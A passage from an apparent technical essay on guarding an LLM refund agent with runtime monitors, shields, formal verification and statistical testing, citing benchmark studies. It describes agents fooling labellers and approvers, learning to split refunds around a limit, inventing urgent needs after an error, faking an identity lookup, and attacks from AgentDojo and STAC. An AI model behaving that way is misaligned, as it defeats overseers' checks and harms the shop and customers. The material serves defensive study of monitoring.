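This figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because only a false "fault reported" label can break the rule. A false "no fault reported" label only blocks a refund the customer should have received. If a fraction q of all labels are false "fault reported" labels, the probability of any violation in n labels is at most nq, whether or not the errors are independent. With q = 0.5% and n = 50, it is at most 25%.

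In another respect, 36% is too optimistic. A labeller's accuracy on ordinary messages is a poor guide to its accuracy on messages written to mislead it, and a customer can keep rewording her complaint. The agent can also mislead the labeller if the labeller reads the agent's summary of the complaint instead of the complaint itself. The learned policy then influences the fact that is supposed to restrain it. The unconstrained chooser could write any summary, including one that fools the labeller, so the proof no longer gives any assurance that a fault was reported. The labeller should therefore read only the customer's original message.

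Anand and colleagues measured how much the choice of labeller matters. The table shows how often an agent using Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts at a task.

| Labeller | One set of 43 tasks | 57 retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 39% |
| Five open models, without extra training | 2% to 7% | 35% to 44% |
| Small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 68% | 44% |

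With a poor labeller, the agent failed nearly every task in the first set, but the retail results hardly changed. The retail tasks may depend less on free text. These figures measure success, so they don't show how often a wrong label let a forbidden call through and how often it blocked a permitted one.

### Facts from records

C1 to C3 need no labeller because the monitor can get every fact it needs from the call itself or from a record that the model can't write to.

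| Fact | Source | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The customer passed the identity check | The identity service's result | A thief has her phone |
| A human approved this amount on this order | The approval system's log | The approver made a mistake |
| What the customer paid | The payment ledger | An accounting error |
| What the shop has already refunded | The payment ledger | A colleague paid her in cash |
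| The amount of the new refund | The tool call | It can't, if the monitor passes on exactly the call it checked |

The shop could treat the rule about opened goods the same way. A web form with a "faulty" box would remove the need for a labeller, but it would record only the customer's claim. If the warehouse inspects returned goods and records the result, the monitor can check whether a fault exists, which is presumably what the shop cares about.

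A rule can sometimes require that an argument come from a record. In He and colleagues' airline rules, the amount of a refund must derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the model can't make up a number. But a refund of twice the fare would still satisfy this rule, because it also derives from the fare. C3 is stronger because it compares the amounts.

Human approval is an input too, and it can be wrong. The proof of C2 shows that every refund above $500 has an approval, but not that the approver was right to give it. If the agent writes the explanation she reads, the learned policy also influences her decision. The agent may be able to ask repeatedly, since request_approval has no guard in the specification. If an approver wrongly agrees to 1% of bad requests and judges each one independently, the chance that she agrees to at least one of 69 bad requests is about one half.

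The shop can reduce this risk by making a refusal final and by filling the approval screen from the ledger instead of the agent's own text. A careless or deceived approver can still say yes without violating C2.

### Training behind a monitor

The model discussed so far was already trained. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, taking actions, receiving numerical rewards and adjusting its policy to earn more. Some errors are too harmful to learn from in this way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues therefore keep a monitor, which they call a shield, in place during training.

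One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres enter per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy without being told how energy use depends on the water level.

The designer supplies the rules and this rough description of the tank. A program turns them into a game and works out which positions are safe, much as the monitor for dead ends does. The resulting shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add six litres. The shield contains no information about energy.

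Alshiekh and colleagues consider two places for the shield. It can stand before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from. Or it can stand after the learner and replace an action only if that action is unsafe. They prove three things:

- The system never breaks the rules, during training or afterwards, as long as the environment behaves as described.
- The shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the description could then force a violation.
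- Learning algorithms that normally converge on a best policy still do so, provided that the learner can see the shield's state and the shield replaces actions in a consistent way.

Shielding often speeds up learning. In Alshiekh and colleagues' driving simulation, the shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. A robot in a small maze did less well when it was penalized for actions the shield corrected, and settled on a longer route than necessary. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in which the learner must reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. It quickly learned to do this with a shield, but without one it never learned to avoid the opponent and its reward stayed low.

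Oh and colleagues prove that a shield need not stop the learner from discovering the best safe policy. If the shield steps in only when an action would lead to a position from which failure might become unavoidable, the best policy behind it earns as much as the best safe policy. In their experiments, shielded learners had no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unshielded learners. The theorem requires a perfect shield and an environment whose behaviour doesn't change over time. A shield that also blocks harmless actions can still lower the best achievable reward.

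### Removing the shield

The theorem also requires the same filter to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues explain why. When the filter replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the training program can punish the learner for proposing the unsafe action, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy will contain no unsafe actions. The program can instead give the unsafe proposal the reward that the safe action earned, but then the learner has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, and its best policy may include them.

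A refund agent trained in the second way might propose a refund as soon as a customer asks. The monitor would replace the proposal with an identity check, the customer would pass, and the refund would go through on the next attempt. The agent would earn its full reward without learning to check identity first. If the shop switched off the monitor, the agent would refund customers without verifying them.

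Researchers disagree about how much a learned policy should rely on a safety filter, or shield. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) says the shield may be discarded once the learner has found an optimal policy, but recommends keeping it when the policy has no safety guarantee of its own. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) argues that filters prevent a policy from learning to avoid unsafe behaviour, so its method trains the policy on violations that would have happened without the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to keep the same filter in training and in use, because the policy has learned to work with it.

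Keeping the monitor is the better choice for a hard limit. An optimal policy that chooses only safe actions would stay safe in the same environment, but training rarely reaches an optimum, and customers will do things that never came up in training.

Most language models, by contrast, were not trained with this shop's monitor in place. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a robotics paper, shows that the form of the intervention matters in such cases. It tested filters on robot policies that had learned from recorded demonstrations. One filter slowed the robot down along its intended path when a person came near. In tests on real robots, the policies succeeded about 80% of the time with or without this filter, which reduced the share of runs with violations from 100% to zero. A more conventional filter pushed the robot off its path, often into situations unlike anything in its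 training, from which it couldn't recover. For a language model, a clear error message is probably closer to slowing the robot down, and silently replacing the model's call with a different one is closer to pushing the robot off its path.

### When the model of the environment is wrong

A shield is only as reliable as its description of the environment. If the water tank's pipe delivers 3 litres per second, faster than described, the shield will let the valve open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank may hold 102.

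The first guarantee of Alshiekh and colleagues doesn't apply when the environment behaves in a way that its description rules out. Their game counts this as a win for the shield, and the shield then allows every action. That makes sense in a proof about environments that fit the description, but it is a dangerous default for payments. If the ledger shows a refund that the monitor never allowed, the monitor should block further refunds until someone finds out why.

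Often nobody has an exact description, so the designer has to estimate one from data. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study rules that must hold with at least a given probability. They compare two kinds of shield on simulated tasks such as a version of Pac-Man. The first takes the most likely estimate of each probability as the truth. With small and medium samples, it often missed the required level of safety, even though the learner earned high rewards. The second calculates a range for each probability and requires

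probability of keeping the rule ≥ 1 − p

for every combination of values within those ranges, where p is the acceptable risk. This shield met the required level in the tests. With little data it was overcautious, and with too little it couldn't be built at all. Its guarantee also carries a confidence level, 95% in these tests, because the true probabilities may lie outside the ranges.

Data can't show that something never happens. If 20,000 refunds include no double payment, the true rate of double payments could still be as high as about one in 5,400, at 95% confidence, by the formula Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use for a single range. Testing the payment tool therefore supports C3 less strongly than using a provider that refuses to pay the same request number twice.

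A shield can also revise its description as it runs. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, but the learner sometimes has to try actions outside the shield's limits to collect the data. This trade-off between safety and exploration may be acceptable in a simulator, but it isn't for C1.

### Does training favour loopholes?

The proof holds for any policy, but it guarantees only that the agent follows the rule as written. The agent can still defeat the rule's purpose, and training can affect how often it does.

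The original C2 limited each refund but not the total for an order. Suppose the shop trains its agent with a reward of 1 for each order refunded in full, minus 0.2 if the customer has to wait for approval, and the approver refuses a quarter of requests. On an $800 order, asking for approval earns 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55 on average, while making two $400 refunds earns 1. Both satisfy C2 as written, so an agent that has tried both will come to prefer splitting the refund. It can learn this without intending to evade the limit or even representing it. An agent that might have split refunds occasionally by accident before training might do so every time afterwards.

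Punishing the agent for blocked calls doesn't help, because the monitor never blocks either payment. Even if the shop doesn't train the model, it may still end up with one that splits refunds if it tries several models and keeps the one with the most satisfied customers.

Some evidence suggests that agents already pass checks without doing what the checks were for. Anand and colleagues found a flaw in SOP-Bench, a set of test tasks that includes registering hospital patients. The agent should look up details such as the patient's insurance status and pass the results to a registration tool. But the simulated tool returns the correct answer whatever the agent passes, and the scoring program checks only outputs. In 68% of the runs that counted as successes for Qwen3, and 48% for Llama 3.1, the agent had registered a patient with details that didn't match the lookups. Training a model on this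 score would reward it for wrong details.

Anand and colleagues saw something similar when agents tried to book business-class flights. The booking tool returned an error stating that business class required an urgent business need, and the agents often then invented one. A monitor that used a language model as judge blocked the invention in ten runs and allowed it in two. Their monitor takes the fact from the user's original request, so an invented reason doesn't affect its decision. Its message also suggests booking economy class, which gives the agent less of a hint about what to invent. These agents were reacting to an error message within a single run, so the results don't show that training had taught them to invent reasons.

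In the experiments with robots, by contrast, policies don't seem to search for loopholes. *FAITH* (2026) rewards the policy only for the task, leaves all safety to the filter, and lets the policy adapt to the filter's interventions during training. The policies in *Turning Safety into Competence* learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections, and *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that training with a filter improved performance and reduced the jerky movements caused by repeated corrections. But the robots had little to exploit, because a rule such as "don't hit the wall" leaves almost no gap between its wording and its purpose. That gap is much larger for rules about refunds, eligibility and urgent needs.

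Optimisation probably favours such gaps wherever exploiting them increases the reward, but none of these experiments measures how strongly. A direct test would train the same language model with and without a written rule and count how often each version defeated the rule's purpose. An easier check for the shop is to count, each time it changes the model, the orders on which unapproved refunds total more than $500. A sudden rise would suggest that the new model has found a gap in C2, even though the monitor has recorded no violations.

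## Can the learned policy itself be verified?

The guarantees for C1 to C3 hold for any model, provided that every refund goes through the monitor and the facts it uses are true. If either condition fails, the shop depends on how the model behaves. A proof about the model would help in that case, and also with rules that a monitor can't check reliably, such as never promising a refund by email.

Researchers have been proving things about neural networks for about a decade, though mostly about small ones. A network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. Given a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, a verifier tries to show that

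f(x) ∉ S for every x in X

Testing can only try some members of X, which is usually infinite.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a tiny network measures how far a refund request is from the approved amount. Its input x is the difference in hundreds of dollars, between −1 and 1. It has two neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, is common in real networks too. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

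The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value of each neuron in turn. Here each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives a range of 0 to 2 for y, which is too loose to prove the property. The range is loose because the method treats the neurons as independent, but both depend on the same x and so can't both equal 1.

One remedy is branching, which splits the inputs and bounds each part separately:

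| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

In both halves y is at most 1, which proves the property.

Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line in x instead of a fixed number. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without splitting. Zonotopes, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents as an efficient extension of interval arithmetic, also record how values depend on one another.

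### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once a verifier has fixed that choice for every neuron, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Its solver treats the network as a set of linear equations and at first allows values that violate the ReLU definition. It then repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only when repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some properties took seconds and others took days, and some runs never finished.

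Verifying properties of a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete. They never certify a false property, but they sometimes give no answer.

The leading verifier today, α,β-CROWN, uses both remedies from the example. It bounds neurons with straight lines, tunes the slopes of those lines (the α), and splits neurons into cases when the bounds are still too loose. It uses another set of adjustable numbers (the β) to include the assumption behind each split in the bounds. Most of this runs on graphics processors, which handle many cases at once.

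Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 verifiers performed in July 2026. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems varied widely:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Paraphrases get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
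| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice for given ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Same, sometimes with only one pixel changing | 18 of 18 |

Three verifiers settled every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of about two minutes per problem, which is impressive progress since 2017. The overall 94% is harder to interpret. Nearly a third of the problems come from the sentence classifiers, and without them the share is 91%. For the vision transformers and CIFAR-100, the designers removed cases that a simple method could prove, so the verifier would do better on randomly chosen images.

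Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT 94 times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN once. Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, settled 3,108 problems without a penalty. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that other software can check, which would be particularly useful for verifiers written by a language model.

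### Why the refund rule is out of reach

For C2, verifying the model would mean proving that it never proposes a refund above $500 unless the records show a matching approval. This is difficult for several reasons.

The most obvious is size. Even Qwen3-8B, a small language model, has about 8 billion parameters, more than 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. VGGNet16 shows that size alone doesn't make a network impossible to verify, but the properties checked for it concern slight changes to one photograph. A refund agent has to handle every conversation that customers might start.

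Verifying a learned policy is harder when its input is text. If each pixel in an image can change by a small amount, the possible images form a simple box of numbers. Text has no such box, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A verifier also can't try every text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens.

The sentence classifiers in the competition show how researchers get around this. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers then generate paraphrases of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all of their numbers, and check whether the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. But a counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box.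 The proofs also don't cover the model that produced the numbers.

The classifiers' designers suggest using verified models as filters for larger systems. The shop could try this with its "fault reported" labeller, which is a much smaller system to verify than the agent. The shop would still need to test the labeller on real complaints.

Verification also requires defining X, the set of inputs. If X contains every possible text, the property is almost certainly false, since researchers keep finding strange strings that make models do things they normally refuse. If X contains only what customers might realistically write, nobody can define it formally. This problem seems deeper than size, because faster verifiers won't solve it.

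Random sampling also makes it hard to guarantee that an agent will never take a forbidden action. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so if the software samples tokens from those probabilities, the agent could in principle write any tool call. The designer would have to make the software always pick the most likely token, or accept a bound on the probability of a violation. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates such bounds by exploring possible outputs token by token, but each bound applies to a given prompt, which for the refund agent would be one point in one conversation.

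Conversations also go on for many steps, and each output becomes part of the next input. Some verifiers can handle a network that controls a car over time, but they rely on equations that describe how the car responds, and no such equations exist for how a customer responds to an email.

### Transformers and proofs from internal structure

Language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to set how much each part of the input influences the others. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so linear bounds on its output are loose.

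The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, use a simpler substitute for one standard component, and label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in only 123 of 200 cases. A verifier called ACT reported robustness in all 200, but this is weak evidence because the networks' designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false result could easily go unnoticed. ACT also received ten penalties on other problems.

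Papers such as *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) continue the work on attention. Better bounds would still not prove the refund rule, because most of this research is about whether small changes to an input can change the output. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that such research has neglected the probability of rare failures.

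*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a more theoretical approach, relating types of transformer to simpler machines that mathematicians already understand. If somebody could translate a refund agent into such a machine, a model checker could compare it with the automaton for C1. This is still far from feasible for a full-sized language model.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a model does its task. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. For four numbers from 0 to 63, a brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. But if the model works by attending to the largest number and copying it, a proof can check each step separately, which takes far fewer calculations.

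"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies and found that a better understanding of the model gave shorter proofs or tighter bounds on its performance. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern in the model's weights. A short proof has to assume the worst about each error, and these assumptions add up until the bound is useless. Larger models have many more places for such errors to accumulate.

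Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later applied the approach to networks that combine two reorderings of five objects (*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, 2024). Their proof ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is progress in understanding networks, but a guarantee that allows 5% errors could not enforce a hard limit on refunds.

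### Replacing the network with a decision tree

It can be easier to replace a network than to verify it. VIPER, the method in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), replaces the network with a decision tree. It trains a network by reinforcement learning, then trains a tree to imitate it. The tree plays the game, the network labels each position with the action it would have chosen, and the next tree is trained on those labels. Positions where a wrong action would do more harm get more weight.

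A decision tree is a series of simple tests on the inputs, so a solver can check it much more easily than a network. Bastani and colleagues produced a tree that provably never loses a toy version of Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Both trees did as well as the original networks. *MAVIPER* (2022) extended the method to several agents that learn together, mainly to make their policies easier to understand.

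The proof covers only the tree, so the tree has to run in place of the network. That works when a few numbers describe the situation, such as the position and speed of a ball. A tree can't hold a conversation, but it could handle the refund procedure. It would test whether the customer has passed the identity check, whether the total exceeds $500 and whether a human has approved the amount. A programmer could write rules this simple in an hour, so the shop doesn't need to extract the tree from a trained model.

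### Predicting violations from past runs

Statistical methods estimate how often the agent fails rather than determine whether it can fail at all. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns from recorded runs and tries to predict violations. A designer chooses a few yes/no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of answers is a state. The monitor counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

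For the refund agent, suppose that each step from the "unverified" state leads to a successful identity check 90% of the time, more conversation 8% of the time, and a proposed refund 2% of the time. If p is the probability that the agent ever proposes a refund before verifying the customer, then

p = 0.02 + 0.08p

so p is about 2.2%. A probabilistic model checker solves such equations for every state. ProbGuard steps in when the probability of staying safe falls below a chosen threshold.

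If the learned chain comes from enough runs, its guarantee is

Pr( |P_learned − P_true| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where P_learned and P_true are the learned and true probabilities of staying safe. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that this takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs for household agents. For driving, a weaker version of the guarantee takes 185 to 1,016.

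Their tests used only 30 runs for each task or scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the results. The household agent, which used GPT-4o-mini in a simulated home, behaved as follows:

| Response to a predicted violation | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
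| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% relative to no monitoring. They also did better on both measures than stopping the agent at the 0.5 threshold. This is further evidence that advice works better than refusal alone.

In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned before every violation. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and its average warning time in seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. At 0.7, the longest average was 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard raised a false alarm in every safe scenario. The driving software wasn't a language model, so these results don't show how well the method predicts a language model's behaviour.

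Early warnings are valuable for a car because blocking its next command may come too late to prevent a crash. A refund monitor can act at the last moment, because money moves only when the call runs. Even with enough runs, a margin of ten percentage points is far too wide for C1. The Markov assumption is also doubtful, because the "unverified" state includes both a new customer and a fraudster on his tenth attempt.

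### How many clean tests are enough?

The shop could also simply test the agent many times without its monitor. Suppose each simulated conversation independently has probability p of breaking C2. The probability of n conversations without a violation is (1 − p)^n. If p is much more than 3/n, this probability is below 5%, because

(1 − 3/n)^n ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

If no violations occur in n trials, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

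| Clean trials | Failure rate at most about |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the shop would need about 4.7 million trials to support the same one-in-a-million claim.

Three million trials may be affordable. He and colleagues paid 3.1 cents for an airline task without safeguards, and at that price the trials would cost $93,000. Techniques that deliberately sample dangerous cases more often, then correct for the oversampling, could reduce the number of trials needed. But *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes adapting these techniques to language models as an open challenge.

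The argument's weaker assumption is that real conversations resemble the tests. Suppose one unusual phrase makes the agent skip approval, and it appears in one ordinary conversation in a billion. Three million random tests have a 99.7% chance of missing it. A fraudster who discovers the phrase will use it every time, and may share it with others. The test result was correct for ordinary customers, but the shop can learn almost nothing from it about the fraudster. Even without a secret phrase, an unmonitored Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the rules far less often on Agent-C's adversarial retail tasks than on the ordinary ones.

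Ordinary changes also weaken the bound, but less than an adversary does. If a holiday sale makes each type of conversation at most k times as common as it was in the tests, the failure rate can rise at most k-fold. No such k exists when an adversary chooses the conversations. A new model or a rewritten prompt changes the agent itself, so the shop has to start its test count again.

After launch, the monitor's log can supply more trials at no extra cost. The log records every forbidden refund the model proposes, including those prompted by real fraudsters, and the monitor blocks each one before any money moves.

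## What does enforcement do to the agent's work?

When the monitor blocks a refund, the agent still has a customer to help. It may verify her identity and try again, transfer her to a colleague, or repeat the blocked request until she gives up. Whether the monitor makes the agent less useful depends on how often each of these happens and what the agent would have done without the monitor.

### Success, safe success and unsafe success

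Most benchmarks count a run as a success if it ends in the right state, for example with the right amount refunded on the right order. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, split this count in two. For n runs:

- success rate = successful runs / n
- safe success rate = successful runs that break no rule / n
- unsafe success rate = success rate − safe success rate

Unsafe success is possible because some rules concern how the agent reaches a result. If the agent refunds $80 to a genuine customer without checking her identity, it breaks C1, but the final ledger is still correct.

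Suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 refund requests, first without a monitor and then with one that blocks every violation.

| What happens without a monitor | Runs | Of these, successes with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Right refund, no rule broken | 55 | 55 |
| Right refund, no identity check | 15 | 5 |
| Refund larger than the customer paid | 10 | 6 |
| Some other failure | 20 | 0 |

Without the monitor, the success rate is 70% and the safe success rate is 55%. With it, both are 66%. The monitor lowers success by four points but raises safe success by 11, so a test that measured only success would make the monitor look harmful.

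### A language model as the verifier

Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 episodes on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline (50 tasks) or a shop (115 tasks). They used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs:

- Direct: the model calls tools with nothing in between.
- General verifier: the same model also plans each step, and then checks each proposed action for mistakes under a different prompt.
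- Verifier with rules: the verifier's prompt also contains the benchmark's safety rules.

Each model attempted each task three times in each design. A script then checked for three kinds of violation: changing a record before verifying the customer, making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit consent, and using identifiers that the model had made up. The table gives success rates, with safe success rates in brackets.

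| Model and tasks | Direct | General verifier | Verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Safe success is below 5% in 11 of the 12 cells, but enforcement did not cause these low rates. Safe success was already between 0.0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and adding one never lowered it. Total success hardly changed either.

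The "verifier tax" in the title is the extra computation. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the direct design. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from 32,500 tokens per episode to 90,100. The general verifier used nearly as many tokens as the one with rules, so most of the increase seems to come from making three model calls instead of one. A monitor written as ordinary code would avoid the extra calls, but an agent that retries after a block would still use some extra tokens.

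The study's best-known figure is that the verifier stopped up to 94% of violations (94.1%, for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks). The paper's introduction and conclusion describe this as a share of episodes, but its results section defines it as a share of proposed actions.

Even as a share of actions, a 6% miss rate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The table of violations shows made-up identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes, or about 970 of 1,035. Only 345 of the 1,035 episodes used the direct design, so at least 625 of the violations got past a verifier. If those were the 6% that the verifier missed, it must have blocked about 10,000 others. The whole study contains only about 2,400 series of rejections, and over 95% of those consisted of a single rejection. The verifier and the script must therefore have used different definitions of a violation.

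The verifier's instructions may explain this, because they tell it to approve any tool that searches for a customer's identity, and the model cheated in such a search. In one retail run, a customer didn't want to share her details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The tool accepted this, and the run counted as a success. That agent had no verifier, but a verifier following these instructions would have approved the search.

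The study also doesn't test a monitor that blocks every action it rejects, because after three rejections in a row, the last proposal ran anyway. This happened in only 28 episodes, and only one of those ended in success. The larger problem is that the verifier was a language model with the same weaknesses as the agent it checked.

In the retail tests, nearly every success by GPT-OSS-20B broke a rule, so a strict monitor would have turned nearly all of them into failures unless the agent found a permitted way to finish. There is little evidence on how often it would. After a safety rejection, GPT-OSS-20B went on to succeed in eight of 25 airline cases and none of three retail cases. More turns probably wouldn't help, since raising the limit on retail conversations from 30 turns to 80 brought no further successes.

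### Checks that raised the success rate

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, to test checks written as ordinary code. In these tasks, the tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's rules forbid it. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

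Four short functions read each proposed call and the current database before the call ran:

- Cancellation: blocks any cancellation that the fare, timing, insurance or flight status rules out.
- Baggage: blocks changes that charge the wrong price or remove bags against the rules.
- Passengers: blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- Reading first: blocks changes to a record that the agent hasn't looked at.

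A blocked agent received the reason and could try something else. Success here means only that the database ended in the right state.

| GPT-4o-mini | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tasks, 250 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Repeat with new random seeds, 750 runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| 26 tasks in which a check blocked something | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| The other 24 tasks | 46.7% | 51.7% |
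| Tasks that succeeded in all five attempts | 8.0% | 26.0% |

The gain came mostly from the tasks where the checks did something, which is good evidence that the checks caused it. The small rise in the other tasks could be chance. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%. But Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once, and the margin of error for the improvement almost includes zero.

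Blocking helped because a forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong, and the run then fails whatever the agent does next. If the check blocks the cancellation, the agent can still complete the task correctly. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the checks and in at most one of 16 without them, because the cancellation check uses the booking record rather than what the customer says.

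This also explains most of the apparent conflict with *The Verifier Tax*. Sah and colleagues mostly counted violations of rules about procedure, such as where an identifier came from, and a run could break those rules and still end in the right state. Reddy and colleagues mostly blocked actions that made the final state wrong. In the shop, C1 is a rule about procedure and C3 is a rule about the outcome.

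The checks helped only when the database contained the facts that decide whether an action is allowed, the tools would otherwise carry out forbidden actions, and the tasks led the agent to request them. On eight retail tasks where the tools already enforced the rules, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the checks added. That difference could be due to chance, though a bug in one check also blocked some corrected requests. On a general benchmark of tool use, a check never fired in 200 tasks and made no real difference.

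Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the benchmark's reference solution and found that the four checks varied in accuracy. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but the baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42. When they started with five checks and removed one at a time, removing the cancellation check lowered success, while removing any of the others raised it. Ordinary code makes the same decision every time, even when that decision is wrong. A correct block also doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete the task. In one task, the agent kept running into a check and failed all five attempts.

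The size of the gain is uncertain because Reddy and colleagues chose and tested the four checks on the same tasks, and didn't try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt. Part of the improvement may also come from the explanation the agent received after a block, which would fit MENTOR's results with advice. If a check crashed, the call went through, which is reasonable in a benchmark, but a monitor for C1 to C3 should block the call.

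### False alarms and missing records

The baggage check shows how a badly written rule gets in the way of legitimate work. A good rule can do the same if the monitor lacks the facts it needs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs of events against formulas in temporal logic. They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an approval before one kind of risky action:

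- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing settings or controlling a device

The runs came from AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that lead an agent to do harm through a series of calls that each look safe.

| Recorded runs | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
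| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
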